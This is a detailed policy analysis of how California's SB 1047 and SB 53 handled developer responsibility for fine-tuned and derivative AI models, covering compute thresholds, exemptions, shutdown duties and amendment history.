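# Developer responsibility for fine-tuned models in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

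## Fine-tuning, open weights and what SB 1047 set out to do

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risks from very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law also by Wiener. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

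Much of the argument over SB 1047 concerned fine-tuning, in which someone further trains a finished AI model, often for a purpose its original developer never considered and sometimes for one the developer tried to rule out. The bill placed its duties on the original developer. From the early drafts to the veto, people disagreed about how far those duties should extend once other people had the model.

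### Weights, training and compute

A large language model is stored as a set of files containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

A model's weights are random at the start of training, and so is its output. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the real next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write prose and code. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

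SB 1047 defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of an already trained model by exposing it to additional data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own record format. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else can later fine-tune the same weights to teach it to comply.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

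$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections.

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens, a few hundred books' worth, takes about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or one part in 400,000 of the original. The number of weights cancels out, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of the two amounts of data. A small amount of data usually suffices because the model has already learned language, facts and programming, and the fine-tuner only has to redirect what it has learned.

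A company that continued training the same model on a trillion tokens of medical text, however, would use a twentieth of the original compute, and with enough further training it becomes odd to call the result the original developer's model. But cheap fine-tuning matters most for safety. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), committed individuals could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

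### Three ways of giving others access

How much a first developer (the company that trained the original model) can do about this depends on how it lets others use the model.

In the most restrictive arrangement, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers can only send text and get text back through a website or a programming interface. A developer can also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training data, the developer's machines adjust a copy of the weights, and the customer queries that copy but never receives it. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. People in the 2024 debate usually called these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact, since developers often don't release the training data and code.

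| | What the developer can see | What it can refuse | What it can patch | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Prompts, answers and the accounts behind them | Single requests or whole customers | The model and its filters, for every user at once | The whole service |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer's training data, the altered copy and its later use | A dataset, a training job or a customer | Filters around the copy; a repair to the weights may mean fine-tuning again | The altered copy, or the service |
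| Downloadable weights | Little beyond downloads and what users choose to publish | Nothing technical after release; license terms depend on the courts | A new version, which nobody has to adopt | The official download, but no copy already made |

The table describes only what is technically possible. A developer may have promised business customers not to keep their prompts, and a fine-tuning customer can hide a harmful purpose in data that looks innocent. Keeping the weights private also doesn't prevent every alteration, because customers can connect a model to search engines, laboratory software or other programs without changing the weights. The California Legislature used a wider term, "post-training modification," for any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, added tools, removed safeguards and integration into other software.

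Theft moves a model from the top row to the bottom row. Someone who steals the weights has everything that someone who downloads published weights has, and the developer loses the same powers it would have lost by publishing them. This is why a good deal of SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, covers cybersecurity.

### The bill in outline

Three organizations sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they formally backed it and worked to pass it. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported that Elon Musk also supported it. Meta, OpenAI,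 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

In the version that reached the governor, SB 1047's duties applied to the developer of a "covered model." An original model was covered if its training used more than $10^{26}$ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The smallest computing cluster under the bill's definition has a theoretical capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but real training runs are well below theoretical speed and take longer. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute figure by regulation, while the $100 million would have risen only with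 inflation.

Before training such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and unsafe modification, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. It also had to explain how the tests dealt with post-training modifications, so testing only the model as released would not have been enough. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

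Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Once the model was in use, the developer had to undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, provide a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

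"Critical harm" was the bill's name for the catastrophes it addressed:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model working largely unsupervised, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime;
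- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A harm counted only if a covered model, or a version derived from one, had caused or "materially enabled" it. The bill did not define that phrase, though on a natural reading it requires a substantial contribution. The bill excluded three kinds of harm: harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm from a model combined with other software, if the model added nothing material to that software's ability to do the damage; and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

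The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could bring a civil action. Where a violation caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions, and the bill listed injunctions without requiring such harm or threat. Its text was therefore broader than Brookings' description of the final bill, which said the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened.

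### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Suppose one company trains a covered model and publishes the weights. A second company fine-tunes a copy on virology papers and removes the model's refusals in the process. Someone else then uses the fine-tuned version to make a weapon. Which duties does each company have?

There are arguments against holding either the first developer or the fine-tuner liable. The first developer never saw the altered copy and could not have recalled it, but only it could have kept the weights private, and it spent the $100 million that made the original model possible. The fine-tuner knew what it was changing, but it may be a few people with a rented server and no way to test for weapons risk. If only the fine-tuner is liable, a victim may find nobody able to pay, and the first developer has less reason to test what its model could become. But if the first developer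 is liable for everything others do with its model, publishing weights could expose it to a risk it cannot limit, however careful it is.

Lawmakers changed who would be responsible for fine-tuned models as the bill moved through the legislature. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page by the bill's supporters, described an earlier version that gave new duties only to the original developers, not to developers of derivative models. By August 2024, the bill would have treated a fine-tuner that used enough computing power and spent enough money as a developer, with the full set of obligations.

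Below that level, the final text required the first developer to be able to shut down a copy only if it controlled that copy. Its duty to take reasonable care, however, covered derivatives of its model whether or not it controlled them. The Los Angeles Times did not reflect this broader duty when it summarized the bill as making developers liable for harm from models "they directly control." The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act onto someone else in exchange for access to the model, including a license clause making every downloader responsible in the developer's place.

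### Dates

Two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and LegiScan's *CA SB53*, record the votes on the two bills.

- **February 7, 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **May 21, 2024:** The Senate passes it, 32–1.
- **June 5 to July 3, 2024:** Three rounds of amendments follow in the Assembly.
- **August 19 and 22, 2024:** The Assembly amends the bill twice more.
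- **August 28, 2024:** The Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- **August 29, 2024:** The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes the bill and announces that outside experts will advise the state.
- **January 7, 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **March 2025:** The expert group releases a draft report, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) recounts.
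- **June 17, 2025:** The group publishes the final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).
- **September 12–13, 2025:** SB 53 passes the Assembly, 59–7, and the Senate agrees to the amended text, 29–8.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 takes effect, with some provisions delayed to 2027, according to the National Law Review.

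## February to May 2024: a first draft with no limit on derivatives

The bill Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024 gave a model's first developer duties that extended to later versions of the model, however much other people had changed them. That bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a "derivative model" as any AI model derived from another, expressly including "a modified or unmodified copy" of a model and a combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition.

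LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions over the next three months, dated March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16. The definition was the same in May as in February, and the June 5 amendments were the first to limit it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–0 on April 2, and the Governmental Organization Committee approved it 11–0 on April 23, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

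### Who had which duties

Nearly all the duties fell on the developer of a covered model "that is not a derivative model." A covered model was one trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, or one likely to perform about as well as a model trained with that much. The definition did not yet include a cost test. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) reports that Wiener told the committee the largest models so far had probably used about $10^{25}$ FLOP. He was therefore aiming at the next generation.

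Unless its model qualified for an exemption, the first developer had three duties before release that concerned other people's versions. It had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, and to stop anyone from using the model to create a derivative that caused one. It also had to "provide reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models," which in practice probably meant license terms. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could cause a critical harm with the model or a derivative.

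The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the model and all its derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person." The text didn't specify which person. If "a person" meant the developer, downloaded copies didn't count. If it meant anyone, no developer could have published the weights of a model that lacked the exemption, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

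The bill gave fine-tuners almost no duties, though its wording was loose here too. The duties to report safety incidents and reevaluate safeguards applied to the developer of a covered model, without the words "not a derivative model." The bill defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, so someone who fine-tuned a covered model could arguably have owed both duties.

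Industry groups read the same provisions in opposite ways. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the definition of a covered model included "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users." Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, read the main duties more accurately. It complained that derivatives got special treatment, making it easier to build on a large company's model than to train a new one.

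The February text also made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, so the state could have collected the whole amount from any one of them. A first developer sued alongside a fine-tuner with no money could have had to pay for both. The April 16 amendments removed that provision.

### The limited duty exemption

A developer could avoid most of these duties by showing that its model wasn't dangerous. The February text called this a "positive safety determination" and required every developer of a nonderivative covered model to determine, before training, whether it could make one. The April 16 version renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

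To qualify, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and account for possible post-training modifications. A model had a hazardous capability if it could be used to enable one of the bill's catastrophes in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to a covered model.

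The procedure went as follows:

1. **Before training**, there was no model to test, so the developer compared the model it planned with existing ones. It could claim the exemption if it expected lower scores on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had the exemption, or than a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities." By April, the planned model also had to have no greater general capability. The developer certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, an office that the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology.
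2. **If the comparison failed**, the developer could still train the model, but only with the full set of precautions in place. These included a written protocol that specified in advance which tests, with which results, would rule out a hazardous capability.
3. **After training**, the developer ran those tests. If the model passed, the developer could claim the exemption and file its methods and results with the division.
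4. **If the model didn't pass**, the developer could release it only with the safeguards described above, and had to certify its compliance every year.

The industry coalition called this a catch-22 because a developer cannot test a model before training it and, on the coalition's reading, could not train it before declaring it safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis rejected that reading. The bill required developers only to determine whether they could make the declaration, and the analysis predicted that most could not make it before training. Those developers would then have gone on to the second step.

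The March 20 version added some protection for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. A claim was unreasonable, and therefore unprotected, if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable only if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, a government body, or a testing organization cited by a government body.

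The exemption was important for open-weight models because a developer that had it could publish the weights without being held responsible for what others did with them. An Assembly committee later proposed eliminating the exemption, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047*.

### Capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning

A model counted as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts, "intending to demonstrate those abilities," had fine-tuned or otherwise modified it. Suppose a model refuses every question about nerve agents, but chemists and engineers hired by the developer fine-tune the refusals away and find that it can then guide someone through a synthesis. The original model would count as having the hazardous capability.

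Such a rule makes sense because training a model to refuse often leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Tests on the model as released would measure how well it refuses and miss what it can do once someone removes the refusals.

But the clause put no limit on how much the experts could add. Nick Moran, a critic of the bill, compared the rule to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in them. He gave the example of a model that had learned no chemistry until somebody fine-tuned it on a collection of chemical weapons manuals.

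The comparison is apt if the fine-tuner does most of the work, as the author of a book does. It is much weaker if a few hours of fine-tuning are enough, because the result then depends mostly on the model's general command of language and science, which came from the first developer. The manuals alone might also have been nearly as useful, in which case the model added little. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much the fine-tuner contributed, and the bill had no measure of that.

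### Unlimited retraining

Suppose a company trains a model with just over $10^{26}$ FLOP, finds nothing hazardous and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and continues training for another $10^{27}$ FLOP. The first developer's share of the total is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{26} + 10^{27}} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that a model at the $10^{26}$ threshold would cost at least $100 million to develop. At the same price per operation, the stranger would have spent about $1 billion. The new model might be far more capable than the old one, but it would still be a derivative model because it is a modified copy. The stranger would have no duty to test it, secure it or write a safety protocol for it. The original company, which did an eleventh of the training, would keep the duties concerning derivatives.

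It's unclear how much a court would have required of that company. The bill required "reasonable" safeguards and forbade release only where the risk was "unreasonable," and a judge might well have decided that a developer didn't have to plan for an outsider with a billion dollars to spend. The narrow definition of foreseeability would also have helped a company that had claimed the exemption.

But the exemption itself required the developer to account for post-training modifications, which included "initiating additional training" in any amount. Taken literally, this standard was impossible to meet, because almost any model can become dangerous with enough further training. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, and Jon Askonas, a political scientist, both pointed out that someone could do this to any open model, however harmless. A pseudonymous commentator, xlr8harder, argued that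 a developer might not even be able to publish untrained weights, which are only random numbers. That goes too far, since an untrained model was not a covered model and its developer had no duties. But the objection was sound for a model above the threshold.

The gap could also have let dangerous models escape the bill's main duties. A company could have downloaded an open-weight model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and trained it with another $10^{27}$ FLOP. The company would have done 99 percent of the training, and the result would have been about ten times the threshold, but the main duties would not have applied because the model was a derivative. The original developer would not have had to write a protocol or run tests either, because its model was below the threshold. People concerned about safety therefore had as much reason to want a limit on derivatives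 as people concerned about open-weight developers.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund was among the bill's sponsors. He suggested that a model should count as new if it was retrained heavily enough, and that whoever retrained it should become responsible for it.

### Combining a safe model with an unsafe one

Charles Foster, an AI researcher who had also raised the retraining problem, replied that a limit on compute would not be enough. In his example, developer A releases a safe model, and developer B releases an unsafe one. Developer C then combines the two using little compute, perhaps with no further training. A has done nothing wrong, but the combined system is a derivative of A's model because the definition included combinations with "other software," and B's model is software.

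The definition of a hazardous capability made this worse. Suppose an attacker uses B's model to design a pathogen and A's model only to translate documents and track orders. The attack would be about as easy without A's model, since ordinary software can do the same tasks. But the bill considered how much harder the attack would be without access to "a covered model," meaning any covered model, and it would be much harder without B's. On a literal reading, A's model could count as hazardous because of what B's model contributed.

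The drafters had some reason to choose that comparison. If the test had been how hard it would be to cause the harm without this particular model, two developers with equally dangerous models could each have passed by pointing to the other's model. One possible fix was to compare a model with what people could do using only models known to be safe. A's model would then pass, and developers of equally dangerous models could not use each other's models as an excuse.

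### Copying one's own model

The definition of a derivative model included unmodified copies, even those made by the original developer. A developer could therefore have trained a covered model and released a copy of it. The copy would have been a derivative model, exempt from most of the duties.

The loophole for copies was narrow, because the developer would still have trained the original and so would have owed the duties that applied before and during training. The release duties fell on the developer of "the nonderivative version of the covered model," and making a copy doesn't change who that is. Those duties also expressly covered harm caused through derivatives. Every company that runs a large model on several servers is running copies of it, so if copying had been enough to escape the bill, it would have exempted all of them. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally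 to achieve its purposes, and a court could easily have rejected the argument that a copy was exempt.

A developer that split its own training in two would have had a better argument. It could have stopped at $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just under the threshold, declared the model finished and then trained a copy for another $10^{27}$ FLOP. The nonderivative version would never have been a covered model, so the wording about release duties is less helpful here. A court could still have treated the two stages as a single training run, but the text had no rule for telling a second stage from a new model.

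### Judging a release by the difference it makes

Foster thought repairing these problems one by one was bad design, because the drafters would have to foresee every case. He proposed instead that developers of covered models have a duty to make sure that training or releasing a model would not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. This is a marginal test, which compares the world after a release with the world without it.

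It handles the earlier examples well. The stranger who adds $10^{27}$ FLOP to a published model saves only about 9 percent of the compute needed to train an equivalent model from scratch, so the original release makes little difference. Fine-tuning away a dangerous model's refusals might take $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, while training such a model from scratch takes more than $10^{26}$. In that case the release supplied nearly all the compute, so the first developer should be responsible. Developer A's translation model contributes almost nothing to B's pathogen designer. Whether a developer releases its original file or a copy makes no difference.

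The test is also hard to apply, because a developer would have to know what other models can do, including models whose makers disclose very little. It could also miss gradual increases in risk. If each of ten successive releases cuts the effort of building a weapon by 10 percent, no single release may count as significant, yet together they reduce the effort to about a third of what it was. And once somebody has published one dangerous model, every later model that is equally dangerous would pass, because the capability would already be available.

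## June and July 2024: when a fine-tuned model becomes someone else's

On June 5, 2024, Wiener amended the bill along the lines Hendrycks had suggested, rather than adopting Foster's marginal test. Under the amendment, a model counted as new once somebody had retrained it using a set amount of computing power. Two weeks later, the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced that limit with a different one, also measured in computing power. The committee's staff doubted that a model's first developer could keep it safe across all the fine-tuning below the new limit.

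### A quarter of the original compute

The June 5 text, reproduced by the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, kept the old definition of a derivative model but added an exception. A fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. For a published model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP, the limit was $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. The change reversed the result for heavily retrained models, although MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described it as a clarification. If someone else had added $10^{27}$ FLOP to that model, forty times the limit, the first developer would no longer have been responsible for the result.

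If the original took $C$ FLOP, the fine-tuner's share of all the computing power in the finished model at the limit is

$$\frac{0.25\,C}{C + 0.25\,C} = 20\%.$$

The first developer therefore stayed responsible as long as it had supplied at least four-fifths of the total computing power. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wanted a stronger bill, welcomed the rule as a major fix and noted that he had suggested something very similar. He argued that below the limit the first developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. Taken literally, that argument would put the limit at 100 percent, where the fine-tuner has used as much computing power as the first developer. Mowshowitz accepted that the exact figure was negotiable and that the rule could still fail in unusual cases.

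A fine-tuner can't apply a percentage threshold without knowing how much compute was used to train the original model, and AI companies often keep that figure secret. The June text therefore required original developers that supplied a model in a form others could fine-tune to give fine-tuners enough information to determine whether they had exceeded the threshold. Mowshowitz paraphrased this as a requirement to disclose training compute "so we can divide by four." For an open-weight model, which anyone may fine-tune, this would have meant publishing the figure.

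The rule set the point at which a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative, but it didn't settle whether the model then became a covered model. Suppose a company fine-tuned a model trained with just over $10^{26}$ FLOP, using another $4 \times 10^{25}$. The company would pass the 25 percent limit, and the finished model's training would total about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but the company itself would have used less than half the amount that made a model covered. If only the company's own computing power counted, the new model was neither a derivative nor a covered model, and nobody had to meet the bill's main duties for it. The text left this open, but adding the two amounts is the more natural reading, because the definition was based on how much computing power had trained the model, not who had paid for it.

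It also left open what happened when several people fine-tuned a model in turn. Five companies could each have added 20 percent of the original compute to the previous version, doubling the total without any one of them reaching the threshold. The sponsors' side addressed this only in August, when the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that a fine-tuner would take on duties only if it had used the full threshold amount of compute itself.

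### The committee's fixed threshold

The privacy committee heard the bill on June 18 and approved it 8–0, according to Plural Policy, a legislative tracker. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 9–1 on July 2. The privacy committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least that much compute produced a new covered model, while a copy fine-tuned with less remained a "covered model derivative," the new name for a derivative model. The July 3 text, which LegiScan reproduces, kept that threshold.

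This removed the doubt about whether a heavily fine-tuned model was covered. The July text's definition of a covered model had two branches, one for original training and one for fine-tuning, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). The fine-tuning branch did not yet have its own cost test.

The committee's analysis gives no reason for the number. It is 30 percent of the compute used to train the smallest original model the bill could cover, which is close to the 25 percent threshold it replaced. Unlike that threshold, it didn't increase with the compute used to train the original model.

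| Compute used for the original | Limit under the 25 percent rule | Limit under the fixed rule | Fixed limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 30% |
| $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 25% |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 3% |
| $10^{28}$ FLOP | $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.3% |

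The two rules set the same threshold for a model trained with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Below that size, the percentage rule moves responsibility to the fine-tuner slightly sooner. Above it, the fixed rule does, and the difference grows with the size of the model. For very large models, the fixed rule was therefore better for first developers and worse for the companies that fine-tuned them.

For example, a drug company might take a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP and use another $10^{26}$ FLOP to train it on chemistry. Under the June text, the added compute is equal to 10 percent of the original, so the company's version is a derivative and the first developer is responsible for it. Under the July text, the drug company is a developer with the full set of duties, even though the first developer supplied 91 percent of the model's total training compute.

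Falling computing prices would have made the fixed rule more favorable to first developers. The June 5 amendments had also added the $100 million cost test for original models, and as computing gets cheaper, a model has to use more of it to cost that much. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. At the lower price, the smallest covered model would have needed about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Every covered model would then have been past the point where the two rules agree, so the fixed rule would always have shifted responsibility sooner.

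The fixed rule was easier to apply because a fine-tuner could check its own records against a number in the statute, so the committee deleted the duty to tell fine-tuners about the original model's training. A fine-tuner would still have needed to know whether the original was a covered model, which depended on the same undisclosed figures. In most cases it could have guessed from the model's size and maker.

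The fixed rule was also arguably better at identifying fine-tuners able to comply. At $100 million for $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold equals about $30 million of computing, and a company that can spend that much can probably afford to test for weapons risk. The argument for a percentage is that it ties duties to each party's contribution, so nobody takes on a giant model's duties after changing 3 percent of it. The European Union later chose a percentage rule, with the threshold at one-third of the original compute.

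The first developer kept some responsibility even after a fine-tuner crossed the threshold, although the committee's analysis describes responsibility as switching to the fine-tuner. The July text still required the first developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" with dangerous abilities. The bill also forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of *enabling* a critical harm, and a court might have found that a model enabled whatever someone built from it. That argument would have been weaker the more the fine-tuner had added.

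### Thirteen trillion tokens and two hundred thousand

California Assembly staff questioned the threshold in their analysis. They pointed out that fine-tuning takes far less computing power than original training. Yet a first developer would be responsible for guaranteeing a model's safety through fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original compute, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible."

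They supported this with two figures. Leaked specifications, which they warned might not be entirely reliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance for customers said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens. The ratio is

$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{13}}{2 \times 10^{5}} = 6.5 \times 10^{7},$$

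or 65 million to one. The same ratio holds for FLOP. If a model had taken $10^{26}$ FLOP and 13 trillion tokens to train, 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning would take about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and cost around $1.50. The fixed threshold would correspond to 3.9 trillion tokens. Everything between those two amounts, a range of about 20 million to one, would have been the first developer's responsibility.

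The doubt about the leak hardly matters, because even if the real training set was ten times smaller, the original training would still be several million times larger than the training needed to change the model's behavior noticeably.

The second figure is weaker evidence, because a change in behavior need not be dangerous. A hundred examples can teach a model to answer in a company's house style without teaching it any biology. But they may also teach it to stop refusing requests, and that may be nearly enough to make it dangerous if it already has the relevant biological knowledge. The comparison shows that the compute threshold is far from the point at which a model starts to act differently, but not how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, which the staff acknowledged was still unknown.

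"Guaranteeing" also overstates the legal duty. The bill had earlier required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. The June 5 amendments instead required "reasonable assurance" that it had none, and the committee kept that standard. Under the amendments, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. A first developer would have had to show that its tests and safeguards were adequate, and a later catastrophe would not by itself have proved that it had failed to do so.

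Even so, the duty would have been hard to meet for both small and large fine-tuning runs. A developer can test small runs cheaply, and could remove its own model's refusals hundreds of times before release to see how the model behaves without them. But it would struggle to stop a stranger with the weights from doing the same. Large runs are hard even to test, because one trial just under the threshold would cost close to 30 percent of the original training budget and would show only how one choice of data affects the model.

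Lowering the threshold wouldn't have solved this problem. If it had been 200,000 tokens, a hobbyist who spent $1.50 removing a model's refusals would have become its developer, with duties to write a safety protocol and hire auditors. The company that built the dangerous knowledge into the model would no longer have been responsible for the easiest and most predictable modification. The staff's evidence supports their doubt about what first developers could promise, but it doesn't support lowering the threshold to the point where fine-tuning changes a model's behavior.

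### A regulator to revise the number

The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division change the thresholds later. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the division would have issued regulations resetting the amount of compute that made an original model a covered model and the amount that made a fine-tuned model count as a new one. If it issued none, the thresholds in the bill would have stayed in force.

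The staff stressed that the division would have little freedom. Its regulations had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to target the models most likely to enable critical harms. In setting thresholds, it had to consider the computing power used for models already found likely to cause such harm, the thresholds in federal law, and advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. Only the legislature could change the $100 million test for original models.

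Because the division would now decide who the law covered, the committee put a five-member board above it. The Governor would have appointed three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, with the Senate's approval. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have chosen one of the other two.

Letting a regulator adjust the original-training threshold made sense because the staff could describe evidence that would justify moving it in either direction. Models trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP might turn out to be dangerous, or models trained with $10^{26}$ might turn out to be harmless. The fine-tuning threshold is less suited to adjustment by a regulator. Raising it makes first developers answer for more of other people's work, and lowering it brings smaller fine-tuners under duties meant for companies with $100 million to spend.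 The division could have chosen between those problems but couldn't have avoided both, because the harm depends largely on the fine-tuner's data, and the bill let the division adjust only the amount of compute.

The July text allowed civil penalties for violations from January 1, 2026, a year before any revision of the threshold was due. During that year, a company could have had to pay penalties under a threshold that the committee's staff had questioned. The July text also set no minimum for the division's fine-tuning threshold, so startups had some reason to worry about how low it might go. An August amendment added a $10 million minimum that no agency could lower.

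### Duties that end where control ends

In the May draft, a "full shutdown" covered copies on every computer in the possession of "a person." On June 5, Wiener replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model and anyone who operates a computing cluster. Including cluster operators could still have covered downloaded copies, because many people run open models on rented cloud machines. A second amendment prevented this by excluding models obtained under a license that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated by the parties. That describes an ordinary open-weight license, which anyone may accept by downloading the model.

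The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was needlessly hard to interpret and still didn't go far enough. The privacy committee then simplified the definition of a full shutdown to mean stopping a covered model's training, a covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer." Because unmodified copies counted as derivatives, the definition excluded downloaded copies outside the developer's control. The committee's staff added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models wouldn't contain a permanent kill switch.

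The words "controlled by a developer" still applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself, so a cautious lawyer could have read "a covered model" as including copies the developer didn't control. The final text, as LegiPlex gives it, also applied those words to the covered model.

Mowshowitz thought this had been the intent all along, but he didn't welcome it. He argued that publishing a dangerous model is dangerous precisely because it can't be shut down afterward, and that the bill exempted open-weight developers from a safety requirement because they couldn't meet it. He was right about the effect of the July text. If someone fine-tuned a downloaded model for attacks on power grids and stayed below the threshold, the first developer had no duty to shut down that copy because it didn't control it, and the fine-tuner had no duty because it wasn't a developer. Cluster operators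 had to be able to cut off a customer's models, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than running a finished one takes.

But no open-weight developer could have complied with a shutdown rule that covered downloaded copies, so such a rule would, in effect, have banned publishing covered models. If the legislature wanted to stop the release of dangerous weights, the rule on release was the right place to do it, and the committee kept that rule for derivatives that the developer didn't control.

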